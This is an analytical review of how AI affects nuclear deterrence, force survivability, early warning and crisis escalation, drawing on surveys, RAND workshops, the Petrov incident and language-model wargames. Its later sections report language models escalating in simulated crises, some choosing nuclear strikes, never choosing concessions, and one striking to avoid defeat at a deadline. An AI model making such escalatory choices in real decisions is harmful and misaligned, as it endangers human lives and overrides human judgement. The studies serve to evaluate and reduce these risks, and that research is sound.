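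The Atlantic Council study recommends a different approach, which it calls deterrence by ambiguity. NATO would make its general resilience obvious while hiding how its most sensitive AI works. This may discourage a cautious opponent, who has to consider that the defences may be excellent, but a frightened one might assume that the hidden systems are for attack. The study also recommends that NATO agree on its own escalation thresholds and delegate some command authority in advance, so that it can respond quickly. That might prevent paralysis, but it could also make NATO's decision-making look more opaque to outsiders.

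### Automating a nuclear threat

Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a tiny p should deter. If C were 4,000 instead of the 40 in the first example, a p of about one in 400 would be enough. But if the other side can retaliate in kind, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the other side may doubt that any leader would do it.

Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately creates a risk of nuclear war that it does not fully control. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, provided the other driver sees it. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect, because a computer does not take the consequences into account unless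 programmed to.

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system is a partial precedent. It looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and, if it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, would pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz examined whether automation could also support aggression.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain, all based on a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against its troops there. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed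 the order. Participants in the first experiment also read an explicit statement that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later experiments to make the contrast less stark.

The table gives the effect of the automated version compared with the other.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of accidental launch |
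|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

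The MPs became less willing to resist, which is the most troubling result because they are closest to real decisions. This does not fully fit the theory, because Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work by making the threat more believable, and the MPs found both threats equally believable. The two researchers suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and chose to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain backing down to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. If the first is right, the formula is incomplete, because it uses a single value for p and leaves out how uncertain leaders are about it.

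The public's answers are puzzling for a different reason. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after NATO acted (p in the formula) by about as much as it raised the perceived chance of an accident if NATO did nothing (r), so the difference between the two hardly changed. A risk that exists whatever NATO does is not a reason to back down, unless backing down would persuade Russia to switch the system off. Respondents may have assumed that it would, or they may simply have reacted to a frightening situation.

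The survey's design also limits how far its results apply elsewhere. In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm the threat, whereas a real government would have to decide whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether someone could override it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that retreat would be embarrassing, or telling the other government privately. They leave the effect of doubt to future research. The MPs, unlike the public, read both versions, and this may have drawn their attention to the difference between them, though random ordering reduces the influence of which came first. Respondents in all three samples answered from home, with no allies to consult and no lives at risk.

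Even with these advantages, the automated threat did not work reliably. In the first experiment, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents still supported defying it. The results are most useful as evidence that a leader might be tempted to automate, which Schwartz and Horowitz stress they do not recommend. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a policy audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) introduce the findings by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is true of the public in the first experiment, but it leaves out that MPs did not find automated threats more credible.

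### What NATO might do about an AI-enabled attack

The Atlantic Council study looked at a case where the attacker uses AI in conventional weapons. Participants at its Washington workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones. They had seven possible responses: diplomacy, sanctions, a cyberattack, conventional strikes, electronic warfare such as jamming, laser or microwave weapons, and a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

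Participants usually ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons. They thought sanctions were too slow for an immediate response and agreed that a nuclear pulse over NATO territory would be unacceptable. The study describes the ranking as based on escalatory potential in one place and on preference in another, so it is unclear whether participants chose electronic warfare because they thought it was safest or because they thought it would work best.

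The order matters for deterrence because it suggests what an attacker might expect to suffer. If Russia expected NATO to begin with diplomacy and jamming, it would expect to suffer little at first, and deterrence would depend mainly on stopping the drones. This is an inference from the ranking. The workshop cannot confirm it because the participants discussed what NATO should do and did not include Russian planners.

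The study also describes scenarios for how things could look in ten years, which differ in whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their opponents feel more threatened. In the scenario it rates most plausible, AI gives a real advantage and opponents feel little more threatened. In another, AI brings no decisive advantage, but countries compete for it anyway and alarm each other. The study's view of which scenario is likelier is based on judgement.

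The study's most dangerous scenario, in which AI brings both a real advantage and greater fear, depends on people disagreeing about what counts as nuclear war. The workshop participants saw a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a nuclear attack, whatever it was called. But some experts in Russia and elsewhere consider such a weapon part of electronic or information warfare, according to a 2017 report to an American commission that the study cites. The study also notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. NATO and Russian commanders could therefore disagree about whether the same drones and the same pulse had crossed the nuclear threshold.

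### When states mean different things by deterrence

Zatsepina believes that differences in how countries understand deterrence could change how AI affects it. In the usual Western account, deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, and it has failed once the other side uses force. Russian doctrine describes "strategic deterrence" as a combination of military and non-military measures that continues in both peace and war. It can include limited force to stop an opponent from doing something worse. Lonergan, drawing on the scholar Dima Adamsky, makes a similar contrast.

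Software could make this worse. In a hypothetical crisis, Russia fires one conventional missile at an empty training ground as a warning. A Western decision-support system that treats any use of force as a failure of deterrence labels the strike as the start of a war and recommends moving aircraft forward. A Russian system, built on the assumption that a warning produces caution, classifies the aircraft movement as preparation for an attack. Both systems work as designed, so better testing for malfunctions would not prevent this kind of inadvertent escalation, which is Zatsepina's main concern.

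Her argument is plausible, but it relies on Russian doctrine, official statements and earlier scholarship, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. States also misread each other's signals long before AI, so the question is how much AI adds to the problem. It could make misreading happen faster, and its recommendations could contain hidden assumptions that a tired official would not think to question. It could also reduce misreading if analysts used it to explore how a Russian planner might interpret a NATO move before NATO made it. Researchers could test part of this directly by giving the same sequence of military events to AI systems built around different doctrines and comparing their recommendations.

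Countries may also disagree about how much technology matters. Black and colleagues note that Western strategists tend to expect new technology to decide wars, whereas strategists in the Russian, Maoist and Iranian traditions give more weight to political will, popular support and indirect methods. The United States and Britain have had better technology than their opponents in every war they have fought since 1945, but they have not won them all. An opponent who takes that history seriously would give d a low value when facing an army with advanced AI, and might attack even after a convincing demonstration.

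## What does AI do to the stability of nuclear forces?

AI could affect the stability of nuclear forces in three ways. It could help a state find and track its opponent's nuclear weapons. It could become part of early warning and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It could also improve conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces or the communications they share with other forces. The same software can lower the risk of nuclear war in one use and raise it in another. For example, a better image classifier could help an early-warning crew dismiss a false alarm, but it could also help a targeting staff find mobile missiles.

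### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a nuclear opponent, an attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time. Suppose the opponent has four missile submarines at sea, and the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability f. The attacker destroys all four with probability f⁴, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − f⁴

The chance that at least one of the four survives is 99.99 per cent when f is 0.1, 94 per cent when f is 0.5 and 59 per cent when f is 0.8. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying all four, the attacker would need an f of about 0.97. Larger forces are even harder to destroy completely. With 100 mobile launchers and an f of 0.95, five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 per cent. Finding the launchers one after another over several weeks is not enough either. Horowitz, Scharre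 and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could help to locate such targets but point out that a disarming strike needs the locations in real time.

The figures for submarines are reassuring only if the four chances are independent, and a technical breakthrough could link them. Software that learned to detect the faint trace of one submarine in sonar data would probably work on others of the same class. Suppose f is still 0.1, but entirely because there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has such a method. The risk to each submarine is unchanged, but the chance of losing all four rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Adding a fifth submarine of the same class would not help, but adding some missiles on trucks would, because a method for hearing submarines does not find trucks.

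Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with space sensors, drones, phone hacking and computer vision, already makes it possible to track and destroy mobile targets, among which he counts submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer, which use location data to work out how a customer drives after an hour in a pub, or whether a teenager has taken the car. The comparison shows how software can find patterns of behaviour in scattered data, but drivers choose to install the app in return for a discount, while a submarine crew tries to avoid detection. Bracken also writes that no technical advantage lasts long because rivals copy or counter it, which should apply to tracking too. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 interview with two former American officials, treats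 transparent oceans, in which submarines could no longer hide, as a future capability.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a RAND model of what it takes to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher whose position the attacker knows. The launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. At an assumed 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, but in only about 3 square kilometres after two. In the model, covering the area one launcher could reach during a ten-minute flight takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, so 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough for one launcher, and if the flight time were only a few minutes, even conventional munitions might be enough.

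Even with excellent tracking software, an attacker therefore needs weapons nearby to threaten these launchers. Diplomats could try to limit those weapons, since missile batteries near a border are much easier to see than software. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers.

The owner of the launchers can also make them harder to find. RAND held three workshops in 2017 for AI researchers and nuclear specialists, and participants at the second disagreed about whether AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes that a second program cannot tell from real examples. This group replied that an opponent can manipulate most forms of machine learning, so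 states would learn to hide their launchers from it. Officials and analysts at the third workshop preferred the cruder method of attacking the sensors and communications that feed the AI. Even an imperfect countermeasure can help. In the submarine example, lowering f from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the chance of survival from 59 to 94 per cent.

But some responses make a crisis more dangerous. Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. According to Geist and Lohn, its leaders came to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive, which helps explain why Russia is investing in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that carries several warheads. A fixed silo is unlikely to survive a surprise attack without special defences, so the leadership would be under pressure to launch before the attack arrived. In 2015 Russia also revealed Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater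 drone that would steer itself around American defences. Geist and Lohn think Moscow probably conceived it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

### When leaders believe their forces are vulnerable

Whether a nuclear force deters an attack depends on the attacker's estimate of f, but the pressure its owner feels to fire early depends on the owner's own estimate, which may be different. Suppose f is really 0.1 and the attacker knows it, but the owner fears that it is 0.8. The attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the whole force, so it does not consider trying. The owner believes it has a 41 per cent chance of losing the whole force, so in a crisis it may prepare to fire early even though its submarines are safe.

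Geist and Lohn base their argument on this gap between belief and reality, and they add that a tracking system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. AI was too weak for this then, but a Soviet planner who heard of the project could not have counted on that. More recently, Russia and China have worried that the technology the United States wants for tracking the launchers of minor nuclear powers could mature into a threat to their own launchers.

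Geist and Lohn sort expert opinion into three camps. "Complacents" think the data are too poor and the decoys too good for even advanced AI to track a whole nuclear force. "Alarmists" reply that leaders will react to what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. "Subversionists" stress how easily an opponent can trick AI, which could help or harm stability. A state that is sure it can fool AI that tracks its forces has less reason to fear a first strike. But if it is sure it can fool an opponent's early-warning software, it may think its own first strike would work.

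The alarmist argument is logically sound, but it depends on leaders holding such beliefs and acting on them. Geist and Lohn offer some evidence that they do, mainly a heated debate in the Russian military press about the country's vulnerability and the return to silo-based missiles. That debate also concerned American precision weapons and missile defences, so it is hard to say how much of the fear is about AI. Participants in the workshops agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants and predated today's language models.

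### Why most nuclear alarms would be false

Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a very accurate early-warning system can be false. Suppose an attack is under way in one of every 100,000 checks a system makes for missiles. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks made when there is no attack. In ten million checks, it detects 99 of the 100 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real, although the system is correct in 99.99 per cent of checks.

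The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time, except in the fourth row, where a more sensitive setting changes two.

| Change | Real alarms in ten million checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Detection rises to 99.9%, but false alarms become ten times more common | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
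| Attacks become 100 times more likely | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |

All these numbers are invented. No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so nobody knows the true rate of attack. But whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms, reducing false alarms greatly increases how much a leader should trust an alarm, while better detection hardly changes it.

A second sensor helps even more. If a radar with the same error rates has to confirm what a satellite reports, and the two make their mistakes independently, about 99.9 per cent of the alarms they both raise are real. As with the submarines, this depends on the errors being independent. If one AI program interprets both feeds and has the same blind spot for each, most of the benefit disappears.

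The last row of the table matters in a crisis, because leaders who think an attack is 100 times more likely than usual should believe an alarm that they would otherwise dismiss. They are right to do so if the danger really has grown, but if they are only more afraid, they may retaliate when there has been no attack.

Software can increase that fear. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program designed to track the balance of power and tell Soviet leaders when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program returned those beliefs as numbers. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and may have found the numbers especially convincing. In 1983, Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that Able Archer, a NATO command exercise,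 was cover for a real attack. Modern AI could analyse far more data than VRYAN, but it would have the same weakness if its users collected the data to please their superiors.

States also choose how sensitive their warning systems should be. American officials worry most about false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on work by the China specialist Lora Saalman, report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their forces would survive one. Such a state might accept the outcome in the fourth row of the table. This supports the paper's main prediction, that the less countries trust their ability to retaliate, the more risks they will take with automation. It also connects the first two routes, because if AI makes submarines and mobile missiles seem easier to find, their owners have more reason to rely on fast automated warning. The prediction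 fits the Soviet Dead Hand, which its designers reportedly kept secret from Washington because they meant it to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire early. However, the Dead Hand is only one case, and the paper does not test the prediction across all nuclear states.

### The Petrov incident

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide whether to tell his superiors that an attack was under way. He correctly reported a malfunction. According to Arab News, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

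Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. In the example above, suppose that one real attack in 50 would begin with only five missiles, while every false alarm shows five. Then only about two of the 99 real alarms would show five missiles, against all 1,000 false ones, and the chance that such an alarm is real falls from 9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Petrov was much less certain that the alarm was false. Horowitz and colleagues cite interviews in which he put the odds at 50/50 and spoke of a gut feeling. He later told the BBC it was lucky that he was on shift that night.

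The Petrov incident is better evidence about the design of warning systems than for the claim, often made, that one man prevented a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done with a different report. Horowitz and colleagues note that the satellites had measured a flash, and the screen could have displayed that. The word "launch" presented an interpretation as a fact and encouraged automation bias. However, a raw measurement takes longer to interpret, which is a real drawback when missiles may arrive in minutes.

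A modern system could include Petrov's rule about small attacks, but only if a designer had thought of it beforehand. Learning the rule from examples would be harder because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks. Geist and Lohn add that people lack this experience too and also have to rely on exercises and simulations, so the lack of examples does not always favour human judgement.

### Using AI to improve warning and verification

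The strongest argument for AI in early warning starts from the third row of the table. Agahi (2026) makes it in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect when a broken sensor is giving unusual readings. Technical faults have caused several past false alarms. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also warns that software able to recognise a launch may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

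Use-or-lose pressure leaves leaders little time to discover that an alarm is false, and Geist and Lohn think that more reliable warning could reduce that danger. They describe a virtuous circle in which better intelligence makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, allies feel safer, the United States needs fewer weapons and its opponents become less afraid. They admit that this would require all sides to have similar intelligence, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems. States that met these conditions would have little to fear from each other anyway. They also say that an aggressive state could take more risks if it thought its software could predict how far it could safely go.

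AI might also protect communications between leaders and their forces. Horowitz and colleagues suggest long-endurance drones that relay messages if satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after jamming. These uses look safer than automated threat assessment, because they help a leader keep control without influencing the leader's judgment of the threat. A government that expects its orders to get through also has less reason to send them early. They acknowledge that many of these benefits are speculative, and any such system would be an attractive target for hackers.

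AI's benefits for treaty verification are harder to separate from its dangers. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines machine learning as a tool for verifying arms control and disarmament. Participants in RAND's third workshop also saw promise in this use, and one group suggested that an AI system could eventually monitor a treaty and rule on violations without people. But software that can count an opponent's mobile missiles in satellite images to check compliance with a limit can also help to find them for an attack. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving inspectors the total number of missiles without their current positions.

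Geist and Lohn's most radical proposal is for a state to share the software that advises it on escalation with its opponent, who could then see what would trigger a response. This might prevent some miscalculations, but the opponent would also learn how far it could go without triggering a response.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

The third route runs through conventional weapons, and AI may never be used in a nuclear weapon or its command system. Conventional weapons can be more useful than nuclear ones for threatening an opponent's nuclear forces, because a leader is much more likely to use them. According to Geist and Lohn, such a threat could lead to nuclear war if the opponent fires its weapons before it loses them, if it retaliates after a disarming strike that only partly succeeds, or if the crisis sets off an accident. Horowitz and colleagues add another such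 threat, autonomous vessels that follow nuclear-armed submarines. They also identify an indirect effect. If AI gives one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side may rely more on its nuclear weapons, even if those are perfectly safe.

Command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces create a further danger. Russia opened its National Defence Control Centre in Moscow in 2014, and one of its main jobs is to combine information for both kinds of operations. If NATO used targeting software in a war to rank Russian command posts by how much Russia's conventional campaign depended on them, the centre would rank near the top. Even if NATO officers meant a strike on it only to stop tanks, Russian officers might see it as the first step in an attack on their nuclear forces.

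The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions in command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. For NATO's targeting software, a firebreak could be a list of sites that the software may never propose as targets. Such a list would be useful, but NATO would need to know which sites also serve Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia might not want to disclose this. The editorial also reports that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not make clear what part AI played, if any. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The case suggests that states are willing to take such risks, and that one strike of this kind need not start a nuclear war.

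AI could also help to disable missiles before anyone fires them. American officers call such operations "left of launch" because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. Army and Navy chiefs asked for more work on them in a 2014 memo. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, drawing on government documents and contracting records, reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a launch and identify what to disrupt beforehand. If all the missiles share the same software, a cyberattack on one flaw in it could disable the whole force. The owner might see no sign of the attack, and a state that suspects sabotage cannot easily reassure itself by counting its missiles.

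### What nuclear states are integrating

In 2020 SIPRI found that every nuclear-armed state had made military AI a priority, but none had been open about AI's role in its nuclear forces. Outsiders still know most about the United States. Besides the Northrop software, Agahi describes plans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in September 2026 for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, listed AI among the things the Pentagon is integrating as it modernises NC3.

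The evidence on Russia and China is less direct. Russia is investing in AI partly to analyse the data that reach its control centre. Russian media say that Perimeter, the system behind the Dead Hand, still exists and uses some kind of AI, though former Soviet officials disagree about how automated it ever was. China is investing in AI decision support partly to recognise a disarming attack sooner. These plans and press reports show much more about what governments want from AI than about what they have put into service.

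Recent commentators disagree about how fast militaries are integrating AI into nuclear command. An Arms Control Association editorial arguing for new restraints describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) repeat their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, but report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack, but it is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their account is more specific about the United States than the editorial is.

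Both descriptions could be accurate if AI is entering nuclear command slowly and the conventional forces around it quickly. Bracken expects the use of AI in conventional forces to spill over into nuclear forces, whatever governments intend. Based on Scharre and Depp's evidence, AI in conventional forces deserves the most attention for now, at least in the United States. The 2024 pledge by Washington and Beijing to keep humans in control of nuclear use does not cover it.

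## Does AI make crises more likely to escalate?

AI could make a crisis escalate by leaving leaders less time to decide, by behaving in ways the other side misreads, by malfunctioning, by making convincing fakes easy to produce, or by giving advice that changes what leaders are willing to do. Researchers don't yet have a real crisis to study in which they know what AI output leaders received and how they used it, so most of the evidence comes from games in which people or language models play the governments.

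### How each kind of escalation could start

Software speeds up some parts of a crisis more than others. Suppose two warships collide at night, and one government needs five hours to establish that it was an accident, mostly spent waiting for the other government to reply. It can wait that long if its rival needs a day to prepare a strike, but if AI planning cuts that to three hours, it has to decide how to respond before it knows whether the collision was an accident. Striking first for fear of being too late would be deliberate escalation. If it only puts its bombers on alert as a precaution, and the rival mistakes this for the start of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent.

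Misread machine behaviour also leads to inadvertent escalation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study that included a wargame, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) observe that deterrence used to be mostly about people trying to understand other people, but now also involves people interpreting machines and software interpreting people. For example, a captain may have to judge whether a drone that turned towards his ship was following an order or a collision-avoidance rule. Software may have to classify a pause that a commander meant as restraint.

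Two programs can also react to each other. Suppose two navies each program their patrol drones to answer any group they meet with a group 20 per cent larger. Ten drones would draw a response of 12, then 14, and the tenth response would have 62. If each navy had instead chosen a group 20 per cent smaller, the responses would have shrunk. Testing one navy's drones alone would not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues recommend evaluating the escalatory potential of new operating concepts as well as new systems, which would cover a rule like this one. They also call for wargames on more scenarios.

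AI malfunctions can cause accidental escalation. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that outdated data, tampering by an adversary or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its users did not intend) can directly influence decisions to use force, even when a person formally remains in control.

Escalation caused by fabricated information is harder to classify. If a government sees a fake video of rival troops shelling its border post and shells them in return, it acts on purpose but believes it is only responding in kind. The rival sees an unprovoked attack. The government has escalated inadvertently, though whoever made the video may have intended the escalation.

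AI advice can lead to deliberate escalation, because a leader who accepts a recommendation to strike does so knowingly. This can happen even if the software works properly and nobody misunderstands anything, so a later inquiry might find no fault to correct. Several experiments examine this danger indirectly by putting a language model in the leader's place.

### Early experiments with language models

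In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, studied what such models would do if they ran a country's foreign policy.

Each simulation had eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. In each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully and others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

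All five models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base) showed some form of escalation, often suddenly. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. According to a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory and unpredictable model was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers human raters prefer. Companies would not normally offer this model to the public as a chatbot.

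The rare cases matter because leaders make many decisions in a crisis. If eight nations each take three actions a day for 14 days, they take 336 actions in total. If one action in 10,000 were a nuclear attack, about 3 per cent of simulations would contain at least one, but the average escalation score might barely change.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023. They also cannot show whether the models escalated more than people would have, because no people played. Rivera and colleagues described the nations as having conflicting goals, with some wanting to change the world order, so some friction was inevitable. They warn that the prompts probably affected the models' behaviour and that the results are not a strong guide to how such systems would act in general.

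*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing comparison with human players. In its wargame, 214 national security experts (107 in an earlier version) played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams made two moves and could choose from 21 actions. The researchers then had language models simulate the teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. Payne, whose own study is described below, summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

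Given the same crisis, the models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. The simulated players barely interacted, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. This is a serious weakness in using models as substitutes for a cabinet, where one stubborn minister may delay a decision long enough for better information to arrive.

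*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues that found troubling inconsistencies in models' crisis decisions. An inconsistent model can be dangerous even if its average answer is moderate, because an official who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios involved disputes over minerals, tests of alliances or fears of an imminent attack.

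In each turn, both players publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder, with complete surrender at the bottom and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities at the top. Payne took the idea of a ladder from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Players read a description of each rung but did not see the numbers the game used to rank them.

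In Payne's paper, the figure of 95 per cent refers to two different things, neither of which is all-out nuclear war. Many news stories reported it as the share of games in which AI had chosen nuclear war.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons | All 21 games |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% of games |
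| At least one side reached the rung for tactical nuclear use, or a higher one | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the rung for a strategic nuclear threat, or a higher one | 76% of games |
| A player deliberately chose strategic nuclear war | Once (Gemini) |
| A simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action into strategic nuclear war | Twice (both GPT-5.2) |

The figures for individual models are lower than those for games, because a game counts as crossing a threshold if either player does. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* wrongly gives Gemini's 79 per cent as GPT-5.2's figure. It also says at the start that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, but later uses the same percentage for signalling.

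The count of tactical use may include players who threatened to destroy cities but fired nothing, because the ladder places that threat above a tactical strike and therefore past the tactical threshold. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any tactical use.

Payne reports that 86 per cent of games included an accident. The accidents came from a rule of the game, which gave the computer a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. Payne analysed 268 nuclear-level actions, about 13 per game. If each had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 75 per cent of games would include at least one, and at 15 per cent the share would be about 88 per cent. The rule alone can therefore explain the figure. Jacobs, in the press article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, also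 misread this figure, taking it to mean that the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

Some of the other results are more troubling. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any of them chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear use also seldom made the other side back down, though the number of cases is small. After a player crossed the tactical threshold, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, but in 4 of 28 cases, or 14 per cent, according to a table in the appendix.

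GPT-5.2 was much more likely to escalate when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. In one game, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the final turn, and its stated reason for a nuclear strike was that the alternative was certain defeat. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more restrained than it was. However, Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

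### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

Payne's rules reward escalation. The player who chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player who proposes a ceasefire while the other launches an assault therefore loses territory. The scenarios also encourage escalation. Both leaders are told in one that whoever hesitates faces total annihilation, and in another that they will lose their allies if they back down. A model that fights under these instructions may simply be following its prompt.

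But the rules cannot fully explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns.

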